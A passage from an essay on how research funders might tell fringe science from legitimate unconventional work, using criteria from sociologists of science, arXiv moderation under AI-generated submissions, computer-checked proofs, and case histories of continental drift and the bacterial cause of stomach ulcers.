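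A group is *primarily oppositional* if it exists mainly to attack some part of established science. Ordinary scientists are also sceptical, but of particular results rather than a whole field. A group has *revolutionary intent* if it wants to overturn as much as possible, or to change what counts as evidence, as creationists do. Einstein and Max Planck caused revolutions reluctantly, and Joseph Weber might have done the same if other physicists had believed his claims to have detected gravitational waves. A funder can't observe intentions, but can ask how much accepted science a proposal discards and whether it needs to discard that much.

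An idea is *past its sell-by date* when scientists have stopped arguing about it, whether or not anyone refuted it. University parapsychologists run careful experiments and publish in peer-reviewed journals, and Collins and colleagues could distinguish their work from mainstream science only by its long run of claims without a breakthrough. Being past its sell-by date is weak evidence against an idea, because scientists can lose interest for bad reasons. The criterion also doesn't help in judging a new program, because scientists haven't had time to lose interest in it.

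The last two characteristics are violations of scientific norms, as in the research tobacco companies bought to create doubt, and an appeal to the public rather than to scientists, as in astrology.

A group can meet some of the criteria for fringe science and not others. Supporters of the Electric Universe, who think electricity matters far more than gravity in space, share one theory and have a joint experimental programme with an initial $1 million of private funding. They therefore avoid pathological individualism, though Collins and colleagues still place them on the fringe for other reasons. Because they have both a cohesive team and a laboratory, a donor who checked only for those would not have identified them as fringe.

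### Two harder cases

For long periods, physicists considered it not quite respectable to work on the foundations of quantum theory, roughly the question of what the theory implies about the world. Journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. According to the historian David Kaiser, whom Collins and colleagues cite, some of this half-fringe work later proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography.

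Under the eight characteristics, quantum foundations counts as mainstream science. That looks right, and better than the decisions of preprint moderators who sidelined or excluded papers by some researchers in the field. But it is a weak test, because Collins and colleagues already knew how the field had turned out. They also write that applying their analysis to such "marshy ground" will be more difficult than applying it to the outer fringe.

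Grigori Perelman is a better challenge to the idea of pathological individualism. He posted the missing steps in a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, without submitting them to a journal. He later declined the prizes and retired from mathematics. Collins and colleagues call this extreme but not pathological, because he posted the proof where the world's mathematicians would examine it. This opened his work to criticism without journal refereeing.

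However, mathematicians read Perelman's work partly because they already respected him. An unknown author could have posted the same pages in the same place and waited years for a reader. That author would have been just as open to correction, but a funder would have seen no criticism and might have wrongly concluded that the author had avoided it.

### Screening before and after chatbots

The moderators of arXiv, the largest preprint server, have had to make these judgements quickly and in bulk. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, describe how arXiv's screening grew stricter. From 1996 moderators could divert unusual papers by people with conventional backgrounds into a "general physics" category, which received about 30 papers a month while the specialist physics sections received about 3,500. Moderators were also told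 to ask whether a journal editor would bother sending a paper to referees. From 2004 newcomers needed endorsement from established contributors, although a university affiliation could be enough.

Collins and colleagues call these criteria "essentially social", since they mostly indicate whether an author belongs to the profession. The moderators relied on them because most fringe papers looked like ordinary physics papers even then. One remaining obstacle was LaTeX, arXiv's preferred typesetting system, because people outside science were less likely to have mastered it.

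A chatbot can now supply the LaTeX, along with fluent English and a plausible list of references. If, to use invented numbers again as in the earlier worked example, 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones used to look professional, a professional look multiplied the odds that a proposal was good by 9. If chatbots let 80% of bad proposals look professional too, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, so a funder learns almost nothing from it. Chatbots may also lower the base rate of good proposals, because bad ones now take less time to write.

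arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools contribute to the increase, partly by making research itself faster, so one can't tell from these figures how many of the extra papers are bad.

arXiv responded by limiting the number of submissions. Since October 2026, each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). A year earlier, arXiv had begun requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review first. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. The limit also applies regardless of merit, so it stops a productive researcher's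 third paper as well as a crank's. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that the decision has intensified the debate over how to protect the scientific literature.

A reader who judged by style would have accepted a great deal of polished nonsense and rejected two important results announced in 2026. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry that had been open since 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the social media post in which he announced it. Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) reports that other mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning. In August Alpöge announced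 another result with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude, that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written".

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, an evaluator can now judge a proof almost independently of how it is presented. If an author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify that every step follows from the earlier ones. Comparing three very different attempts on the invariant subspace problem shows what difference this makes.

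The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a rule that moves the points in the space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

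In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, someone found a gap within days. Gallardo and Cowen could not close it, so they withdrew the paper and promised to announce nothing further until other specialists had reviewed the work. In 2016 they published a useful part of it without claiming to solve the problem. Their handling of the error is a clear example of legitimate conduct.

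In 2023 Per Enflo also announced that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. He had settled the problem for a more general class of spaces in the 1980s. Brownlowe (2023), in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*, noted that Enflo's paper had 13 pages and a single reference. Other specialists never confirmed the proof.

Then on 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator that leaves no such subspace in place. An internal research model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and a Lean version passed two external proof checkers. The author had no degree or career, and the paper was shorter than Enflo's, so a reader judging by reputation and length would have favoured the wrong answer.

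Even after a computer checks a proof, a person has to compare the statement in Lean with the one mathematicians care about, because, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine verifies that they match. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) made this comparison and found that the formal statement concerned the right kind of space. The auditors also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers. When they removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, the proof failed as it should.

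Reading a statement takes much less work than reading its proof. In November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, at first without a written paper. No referee could have read it all, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state.

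For a funder, the more serious limit of machine checking is that it establishes whether a theorem is correct, not whether it is relevant. An inventor of perpetual-motion machines could write a sound proof in Lean that a frictionless wheel turns forever, but the actual machine would still stop because it has friction. A program that uses mathematics to reach conclusions about the world has to argue separately that its definitions and assumptions fit the world, which Lean can't check. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, a mathematician commenting on another set of AI results expected university teaching to put more weight on formulating problems and on critical verification. Funders will probably have to give more weight to these skills too.

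### Six tests

An evaluator who sets presentation aside can still ask six questions about a program, with help from specialists where necessary. Each question has support from the philosophers, the checklists or the fieldwork, but nobody has yet measured how well any of the six works.

| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-result test | Has the program named results, short of its final goal, that could come out against it? | Popper's falsifiability and Fleisher's case for testability; the 50-point item in the crackpot index |
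| Specialist-engagement test | Have competent specialists read, criticised or built on the work? | The fieldwork on pathological individualism; the RAND checklist's public verifiability |
| Response-to-failure test | Do the proponents change or narrow their claims when a check fails? | Lakatos on degenerating programmes; Langmuir's symptom of excuses made up on the spot |
| Fit test | Does the idea agree with established knowledge, and is there a possible mechanism? | Šešelja and Straßer's potential consistency; Langmuir's "fantastic theories"; the fieldwork on revolutionary intent |
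| Standing test | Do the proponents have relevant training and a record of sound work? | The RAND checklist's item on authority; endorsement on arXiv |
| Growth test | Can people outside the founding group use the methods to get new results? | Lakatos and Laudan on progress; the RAND checklist's fruitfulness; Langmuir's remark that only supporters could reproduce the effects |

The intermediate-result and response-to-failure tests bear most directly on legitimacy, because they concern whether errors can be discovered. The fit and standing tests relate more to whether an idea is likely to be right or its authors competent, and a crackpot with a doctorate can pass the standing test. The six tests are also not independent. Specialists are more likely to read someone with standing, and people can extend a method only after reading about it, so a funder who multiplied six separate likelihood ratios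 together would be much too confident.

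## Continental drift, 1912 to 1967: a right idea with a wrong mechanism

Most geologists rejected continental drift for about fifty years after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and then nearly all accepted it within about ten. An outsider applying the six tests could have reached quite different judgements in 1915, 1926 and the mid-1950s. To avoid hindsight, the account of each date uses only what people knew at the time.

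### 1915: a meteorologist's book

Wegener, a German meteorologist and polar explorer, presented his idea of continental drift to a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt in January 1912 and expanded it into a book in 1915. In *Die Entstehung der Kontinente*, Wegener (1912) called the idea a first attempt to explain continents and ocean basins by a single principle, the sideways movement of continental blocks. He thought the continents had once formed one landmass, Pangaea, which broke up and drifted apart.

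Wegener's theory competed with two older ones. Contractionists, led by the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess, thought the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, so that its crust wrinkled into mountains and sometimes collapsed to form new oceans. Permanentists, who followed the American James Dwight Dana, thought continents and oceans had stayed in place since they first formed.

Other people had collected most of Wegener's evidence. The coasts of South America and Africa fit roughly together. Related fossils turn up on both sides of oceans, as do earthworms and snails that could hardly have crossed the water. Mountain belts and coal basins stop at one coast and seem to continue at the other. Glaciers left deposits in South Africa and Australia at a time when other regions were warm, so a colder Earth could not explain them.

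Contractionists explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. By 1915, however, measurements supported *isostasy*, the principle that continents are made of lighter rock floating on denser material. A bridge of light rock could not sink to the ocean floor any more than an iceberg could. The Irish physicist John Joly had argued in 1909 that radioactive rocks produce enough heat to stop the Earth from cooling, but contractionists needed about 1,200°C of cooling to account for the Alps. Permanentists had no good explanation for the fossils.

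Wegener was weakest on what moved the continents. He suggested a "pole-flight" force, produced by the Earth's rotation, that pushes towards the equator, and a westward drag from the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. These directions fit his theory of mountains because he thought ranges such as the Andes and the Himalayas were the crumpled front edges of moving continents. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* explains that such ranges mostly lie on the continents' western and equatorial sides. But he had not shown that either force was strong enough to move continents.

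Wegener did offer a way to check whether the continents were still moving. In 1912 he estimated that Greenland and Europe were separating by about two metres a year, which astronomers might detect by measuring Greenland's longitude repeatedly. *On the origin of continents* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that the measurements he relied on suggested ten metres a year, five times his estimate. Šešelja adds that his results were well within the margin of error, partly because successive expeditions may not have measured from exactly the same spot.

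An outsider in 1915 would have found that Wegener had named a result that could count against drift, but that nobody had yet measured it properly. On the fit test, drift agreed with isostasy better than land bridges did, but Wegener had no adequate force to explain how continents moved. He had a good record in meteorology and almost none in geology, which he had been reading seriously for only a few months when he gave his lecture. There was little evidence for the other three tests, because the war limited discussion among specialists, hardly anyone else had used the idea to find anything new, and Wegener had not yet had to respond to a clear failure.

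### 1926: the debate in New York

Most North American geologists learned of continental drift from the 1924 English translation of Wegener's book. In November 1926 the Dutch oil geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, who favoured drift, organised a discussion of the theory for the American Association of Petroleum Geologists in New York. *Theory of continental drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and Chamberlin, 1928) contains the papers from that discussion and others from additional contributors. According to *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011), van der Gracht had asked for extra papers from supporters who had not attended. Even so, judging by the abstracts that Krill reprints, seven of the 14 contributors opposed the theory, and all seven worked in the United States.

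Some of their objections were specific. Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, found that Wegener's fit left gaps of up to 1,500 miles. He also wrote that the two sides of the Atlantic shared at most 5% of their fossil species, when a single landmass should have produced 50 to 75%. Yet he granted that the continents seemed to have moved horizontally by some unknown amount. Bailey Willis of Stanford argued that the matching coastlines counted against drift, because tearing a continent apart would have destroyed the match. William Bowie of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey asked how an ocean floor too weak to resist a continent could have violent earthquakes and steep slopes.

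Physicists had meanwhile examined the forces Wegener proposed. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published an influential book in 1924. According to Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, he needed only a few calculations to show that the forces were far too weak to move continents. The historian Homer Le Grand, whom Šešelja quotes, says a force nearly a million times stronger was needed. Jeffreys also argued that earthquake waves travel through the Earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid, so there was no fluid for continents to float in.

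Wegener and another supporter of drift, the American geologist Reginald Daly, answered the point about earthquake waves by saying that rock might resist a sudden shock but flow under slow, steady pressure. Their example was Scandinavia, which was still rising after losing its ice sheet, and this suggested that rock was flowing back underneath. But a thick ice sheet presses far harder than the forces Wegener had named, so the example did not show that those forces could move a continent.

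Van der Gracht thought geologists should not reject drift just because they lacked a mechanism. When he was a student, eminent geologists denied that huge sheets of rock could have slid over one another in the Alps. Fieldwork later proved that they had, though how it happened remained "almost as much a riddle as it was then". This is a fair reply to someone who rejects a phenomenon only because nobody can explain it (the magnetic sense of birds, discussed in a later section, is a similar case). But drift had a worse problem than a missing explanation, because if a force a million times stronger existed, physicists should already have noticed it.

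Some geologists had a way to test the theory without knowing the mechanism. The American Frederick Wright proposed treating the similarity between South Africa and South America as a prediction and sending an expert to check it. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit, a leading authority on South African geology, to visit South America in 1923. Du Toit found that rocks facing each other across the Atlantic could be more alike than rocks much closer together on the same continent. He concluded that the two coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart. His full report came out in 1927, too late for the New York meeting.

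Opinion on drift depended a good deal on where geologists worked. Du Toit in South Africa, Émile Argand in Switzerland and several Australians supported it. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) describes German opinion as ranging from emotional rejection to active acceptance, and French comments as lofty and sceptical. Works in Progress reports the historian Henry Frankel's explanation that geologists mostly trusted their own fieldwork and that of people they knew. If drift solved no puzzle in their local rocks, they could easily dismiss it.

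The historian Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on American methods. As Fano and Macchia summarise her account, American geologists distrusted speculation and used a version of isostasy that fit poorly with drift. They also inferred past climates from fossils, and worried that moving continents would make such inferences unreliable. Whatever the cause, a funder who consulted only American specialists in 1926 would have heard a more negative view than one who also consulted specialists in Cape Town.

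Drift would have passed the specialist-engagement test easily in 1926, since leading geologists on several continents were arguing about its details. Its supporters by then included people with the geological training that Wegener lacked. It was also doing better on the growth test, since Argand had used it to explain how mountain ranges form and the oil geologist Arthur Wade had found it helpful for understanding the structure of New Guinea. Du Toit's trip was a good intermediate-result test, and new longitude measurements were under way. Drift's result on the fit test was still mixed, because isostasy favoured it over land bridges but the forces Wegener proposed failed on physical grounds.

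Wegener's response to failure was harder to judge. Critics pointed to what looked like glacial deposits near Boston, which his maps placed in the tropics when they formed. He replied that nobody knew whether the deposits were really glacial. An outsider could not have told whether this was a reasonable doubt or a convenient excuse.

### The mid-1950s: a better theory with fewer people working on it

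In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who studied radioactivity, proposed a different mechanism. He suggested that radioactive heat keeps the rock under the crust slowly circulating and that these currents carry the continents along. By then Wegener had admitted that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared". Even Jeffreys conceded that Holmes had made drift physically possible, though he still thought it very unlikely. Holmes called his idea a working hypothesis and listed the calculations it still needed.

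American opinion hardened anyway. *American Intransigence* (2007) attributes this less to the New York meeting than to the 1928 volume and two coordinated articles by Willis and Schuchert in 1932. The two men proposed narrow land bridges that had risen from the ocean floor and sunk again. Fano and Macchia object that the only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. A funder who applied the response-to-failure test to both sides would have seen established geologists adding an assumption to save their own theory.

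Work on drift then nearly stopped. Wegener had died in Greenland in 1930, the Second World War took many geologists away from research, and du Toit died in 1948. An international campaign to measure longitudes had ended in 1933 without finding any significant movement. Willis called drift a fairy tale in the title of a 1944 article, and critics still publicly ridiculed its advocates in the 1950s.

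An outsider in the mid-1950s would therefore probably have judged drift more harshly than one in 1926, even though Holmes had reduced its main physical difficulty. The theory had almost stopped producing new results, and it resembled the ideas that Collins and colleagues call past their sell-by date. The measurement that Wegener had hoped would prove him right had found nothing. Many specialists an American funder might have asked no longer took the subject seriously. But Holmes and du Toit had good scientific records, and drift's supporters had responded well to criticism by replacing the discredited forces. Du Toit had also replaced Wegener's single landmass with two to explain more of the evidence. A well-informed outsider might also have heard that physicists had started to measure the magnetism of old rocks.

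### What magnetism and the ocean floor showed

Molten rock that contains magnetic minerals records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. From this record, physicists can estimate where the magnetic pole was, relative to the rock. In the 1950s they found that rocks of different ages on one continent gave different positions for the pole. Movement of the pole could explain this, but not why the paths traced by rocks on different continents disagreed. Moving the continents relative to each other made the paths agree.

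More evidence came from the ocean floor. Works in Progress reports that the US Navy, which wanted better maps for its submarines, paid for nearly 90% of academic oceanography in the 1950s. Surveys off the west coast of North America found long stripes of rock with alternating magnetic directions. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that hot rock rises at ocean ridges, spreads out on both sides as new ocean floor and eventually sinks at deep trenches. The following year Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews pointed out that this would explain the stripes, because the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses and each new strip of floor records the field's direction as it cools. Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but publishers rejected it.

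Surveys found similar stripes beside other ridges, and over the next few years geophysicists worked out how rigid plates move over the Earth's surface. The theory became known as plate tectonics, and by 1970 almost all geologists accepted it. It removed the old physical objection, because continents do not have to push through the ocean floor if the floor moves with them. Jeffreys had been right about Wegener's forces, but that did not show that the continents had stayed still.

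By the mid-1980s astronomers could measure the movement by comparing when radio signals from distant quasars reached telescopes on different continents. The continents move at 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year, so Wegener's figure of ten metres for Greenland was hundreds of times too high. The longitude campaign found nothing because its instruments could not detect such slow movement in a few years. Wegener had named a proper intermediate result, but neither the apparent success nor the later failure provided much evidence. A funder should therefore ask how small an effect the planned measurement could detect. Geologists have also reassigned the Boston deposits to a much earlier period, so Wegener's doubts about them were reasonable.

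### Worth pursuing before it deserved belief

Šešelja and the philosopher Erik Weber asked whether geologists in the first half of the twentieth century should have considered drift worth pursuing. They used a strict version of Šešelja's criteria, which requires a theory to have some plan for dealing with each of its major problems. Any theory that meets this standard is certainly worth pursuing, though others may be too.

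On this analysis, drift met the criteria from the start. It used one hypothesis to explain facts for which its rivals needed extra hypotheses, and it agreed with isostasy. The forces Wegener proposed were inadequate, but even they counted in drift's favor, because they gave other people something definite to calculate. In the 1920s and 1930s, du Toit, Holmes and others made the kind of progress the criteria require of an older theory. The same analysis implies that geologists were entitled to withhold belief, but that it was irrational to say nobody should work on drift.

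Šešelja and Weber also found that many of drift's supporters and opponents did not really contradict each other. Most supporters called it only a promising working hypothesis. Chester Longwell of Yale found the evidence unconvincing at the symposium but thought the idea might still produce valuable results if people tested it fairly alongside others. But Schuchert was still calling it "the Wegener sliding circus" in 1931. American geologists had a tradition of considering several working hypotheses at once, and by that standard drift should have been one of them.

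The historian Rachel Laudan wrote that drift research stood still or even went backwards between 1930 and 1955. Šešelja and Weber reply that this overlooks the 1930s, but they accept that little happened in the 1940s, when hardly anyone was working on drift. They also did not assess the rival theories, which may have been worth pursuing too. A funder could accept their whole argument and still spend no more on drift than du Toit's journey cost.

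Fano and Macchia make the stronger claim that the evidence made drift probably true by the 1930s. They start by giving drift a 5% probability, then estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if drift were true and if it were false.

| Evidence | Likelihood if drift is true | Likelihood if drift is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
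| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The ratios multiply to 81, which turns starting odds of 1 to 19 into 81 to 19, or a probability of 81%. But this treats the first three kinds of evidence as almost independent, and they may not be. A sunken continent, for example, would have explained both the fossils and the matching rocks. If climates, fossils and rocks together count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 9, the product falls to 1 and the probability stays at 5%. Fano and Macchia may also have judged drift too harshly in one respect, since the instruments of the time could not have detected slow movement. Because the result depends so much on these choices, the calculation is a better argument for doing more research than for believing the theory.

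### Did evidence change geologists' minds?

Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, argues that neither better evidence nor better theories are enough to explain why geologists accepted drift. He describes a long contest between two styles of thought, *fixism* (the expectation of stable structures) and *mobilism* (the expectation of change). The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius had suggested in 1596 that America had been torn away from Europe and Africa, and others proposed similar ideas over the following centuries but persuaded few people. On Pellegrini's account, drift succeeded once mobilists began to fill university posts, when evolution had already made ideas of change familiar in biology. He notes that several distinguished scientists, including Jeffreys, still opposed drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964.

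Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, quotes a 2020 reply in which Weber and Šešelja said that geologists rejected Wegener's theory mainly because it conflicted with accepted physics, not because it lacked evidence. They added that geologists in the 1960s accepted Hess's theory, not Wegener's, and that the two differed in crucial ways. Pellegrini answered that a philosopher can find one theory better than another without learning why scientists changed their minds. He said that Weber and Šešelja had ignored his evidence about how geologists behaved.

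Pellegrini's main evidence is a survey of American geologists, 22% of whom had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% by 1977. He stresses that acceptance had little to do with how well people knew the recent literature. But his 2019 article says that recent converts and firm opponents were equally unaware of the new work, while his 2022 article says that they were equally well versed in it. The 2019 article also says that the geologists who knew the modern evidence best had accepted drift before 1970, which suggests that evidence did matter to the people who read it. Two styles of thought that had coexisted for centuries also do not explain well why opinion shifted so quickly just after the ocean-floor discoveries.

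Pellegrini is more persuasive about the geologists who did not follow the literature, since they must have formed their opinions some other way. Krill, who calls his book a revisionist history, thinks textbooks were important because they taught students to assume that continents stay put. If so, a funder who polled American geologists in 1955 would have counted many people who had never examined the case for drift themselves. The funder would have learned more by asking each of them what they had read and which observations they thought drift could not explain.

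## Helicobacter and stomach ulcers: abandoned early, accepted within about a decade

Doctors accepted that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers roughly a decade after two Australians announced in 1983 that they had found the bacterium, whereas geologists took about fifty years to accept continental drift. But other researchers had blamed bacteria much earlier and had given up, so a funder who considered the theory at that time would have seen what looked like a failure.

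Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or duodenum, the first part of the intestine. They were uncommon before 1850, according to *The rise and fall of the peptic ulcer* (2026), but over the next century they became the most common reason for admission to hospital wards.

### Wrong bacteria and failed replications

Microscopists had identified bacteria from stomach ulcers by 1875. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how difficult it was to show which of them, if any, caused the disease. In 1907 and 1908, Turck linked ulcers to *Bacillus coli*, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci and tried to produce ulcers with them. His work became well known, but later researchers could not reproduce his results using his technique.

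Rosenow thought the bacteria began in places such as the teeth and tonsils and reached the stomach through the blood, so he advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. Critics answered that nobody could safely remove every source of infection, and that many people with such infections were healthy. By 1940 his theory had lost most of its support. These failures were evidence against particular microbes and a particular route to the stomach, but some other bacterium could still have been responsible. However, an outsider would mainly have seen a series of failed claims.

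Meanwhile, doctors could treat stomach acid. In 1910 Karl Schwarz coined the rule "no acid, no ulcer". The surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that high acidity alone could cause ulcers, and in 1943 he introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. It remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Other doctors blamed stress or an "ulcer personality", particularly after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. In 1950 two researchers proposed a formula that added up the contributing causes, including personality, emotional crises and heredity but not bacteria, and divided the sum by the patient's resistance.

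### Palmer's study of 1,180 people

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in samples of stomach lining from 1,180 people. About a fifth of them were healthy, and the rest had stomach or bowel complaints.

Many writers have said that this study led scientists to abandon the bacterial theory. Barry Marshall, who had helped to revive the theory, and three co-authors wrote in a 2002 history that Palmer "established the dogma that bacteria could not live in the human stomach" (quoted by Radomski and colleagues). Pollock (2014), in *From Dyspepsia to Helicobacter*, also describes researchers abandoning the subject after a negative result, which he dates to 1952. Philosophers have used the episode as the standard illustration for Kevin Zollman's network model, discussed in a later section.

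Palmer's method could not support his conclusion. He coloured his samples with haematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure well but is unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Silver stains show them clearly, and pathologists already used silver to find the spiral bacterium that causes syphilis. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron, whose paper Palmer cited, had found spiral bacteria in the stomachs of some ulcer patients and stressed the need for silver. The size of Palmer's study made it look authoritative, but examining more samples doesn't help if the stain doesn't show the bacteria. The longitude campaign that looked for continental drift had a similar flaw.

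### Had researchers already given up?

Radomski and colleagues doubted that Palmer's study had the effect people credit it with, so they looked at research published in the decade before it. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 indexed under the causes of peptic ulcer, and found 162 usable papers. They then searched the text for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria) and read each matching passage.

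Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of them. Radomski and colleagues also counted articles in the whole database, before and after Palmer:

| English-language articles mentioning "peptic ulcer" | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,579 | 3,251 |
| Also mentioning a word that begins with "bacter" | 10 | 13 |
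| Also mentioning a word that begins with "acid" | 71 | 136 |
| Also mentioning vagotomy | 234 | 205 |

Articles mentioning bacteria made up about 0.4% of the total both before and after 1954, which suggests that Palmer did not end an active line of research. Most of the ten earlier articles dealt with subjects other than the bacterial theory, such as infection after an ulcer had perforated.

The search may have missed some relevant papers, because it covered only work in English, most of it American, and because software rather than people had indexed 80 of the original 186 results. Only a large number of missed papers would change the conclusion. A more serious limit is that the search starts in 1943, so it cannot show whether the theory faded slowly, collapsed at some earlier date or was never popular. Radomski and colleagues also couldn't count citations of Palmer's paper, because the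 records for those years are too sparse. Palmer's paper may still have discouraged someone who was thinking of returning to the subject.

### What a researcher could have done in the 1950s

Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that the theory was still worth pursuing after Palmer's study. Following Lakatos, they ask whether its supporters could reasonably keep the central idea despite the negative result, and whether they had further research to do. They answer yes to both. Palmer's stain had a known weakness, which was a good reason to doubt his result. Researchers could have repeated his study with a silver stain or tried antibiotics on ulcer patients. Stomach acidity was a weaker objection than it seemed, because earlier work had shown that some bacteria resist acid better than others.

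Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy* gives reasons to think an earlier start would not have got very far. Doctors had no simple, safe way to take stomach samples from living patients until flexible endoscopes, viewing tubes passed down the throat, became widely available in the late 1970s. Bacteriologists also had to learn to grow unusually demanding species, and nobody grew any relative of the ulcer bacterium until 1968. Funding in 1954 could not have produced a quick proof. But repeating Palmer's study with a different stain required neither advance, since he had taken his samples without them.

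John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. His surviving notes do not record how each patient fared, and he never saw or grew the bacteria he blamed for the ulcers. An American journal rejected his paper in 1966, and two years later the Athens Medical Association's disciplinary committee fined him for distributing an unapproved medicine and publicising it to attract patients.

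Lykoudis's conduct is hard to classify. He patented his pill and relied on patients' testimony, as promoters of worthless remedies do. But in 1967 he asked the Greek government to test it on 100 ulcer patients in a state hospital, giving half of them the usual treatment, and he accepted that a bad result would make him "a laughing stock". The government refused. According to Science-Based Medicine, Nicholas Gonzalez, a later promoter of an unproven regimen, also pleaded for proper trials, so the offer alone doesn't separate an innovator from a quack. The government could have found out which Lykoudis was by running the trial, which would have been fairly cheap, although the doctors would have had to watch for the antibiotics' side effects.

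### Perth, 1979 to 1984

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Western Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach, though he was not looking for the cause of ulcers. He asked for a silver stain, which showed the bacteria clearly, and over the next two years he found them in many other samples, usually from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Marshall, then a trainee in internal medicine, joined him in 1981.

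Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, describes the care Warren and Marshall took in their first systematic study. Between April and June 1982 they collected samples from 100 patients who were already scheduled for endoscopy. Separate departments coded the questionnaires, the endoscopy reports and the bacteriology, and nobody knew any patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. The bacterium was strongly associated with gastritis, and all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had it.

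The laboratory had meanwhile failed more than thirty times to grow the organism, partly because staff discarded the plates after 48 hours. In April 1982 they left one in the incubator for five days over the Easter weekend, and colonies appeared. The organism was a new species, which bacteriologists later named *Helicobacter pylori*.

Warren and Marshall announced the bacterium in The Lancet in 1983 and published their full results there in 1984. They wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, but that the bacterium probably helped cause ulcers.

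Microbiologists traditionally test whether a microbe causes a disease by trying to infect a healthy animal with it. Marshall tried this with pigs and failed. In 1984, after an endoscopy had shown that his stomach was healthy, he swallowed a culture of the bacteria. A week later he was vomiting, and samples from his stomach showed gastritis and the spiral bacteria. He recovered before an ulcer could develop, so he had shown only that the bacterium could cause gastritis in one person.

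### The story of the ridiculed outsider

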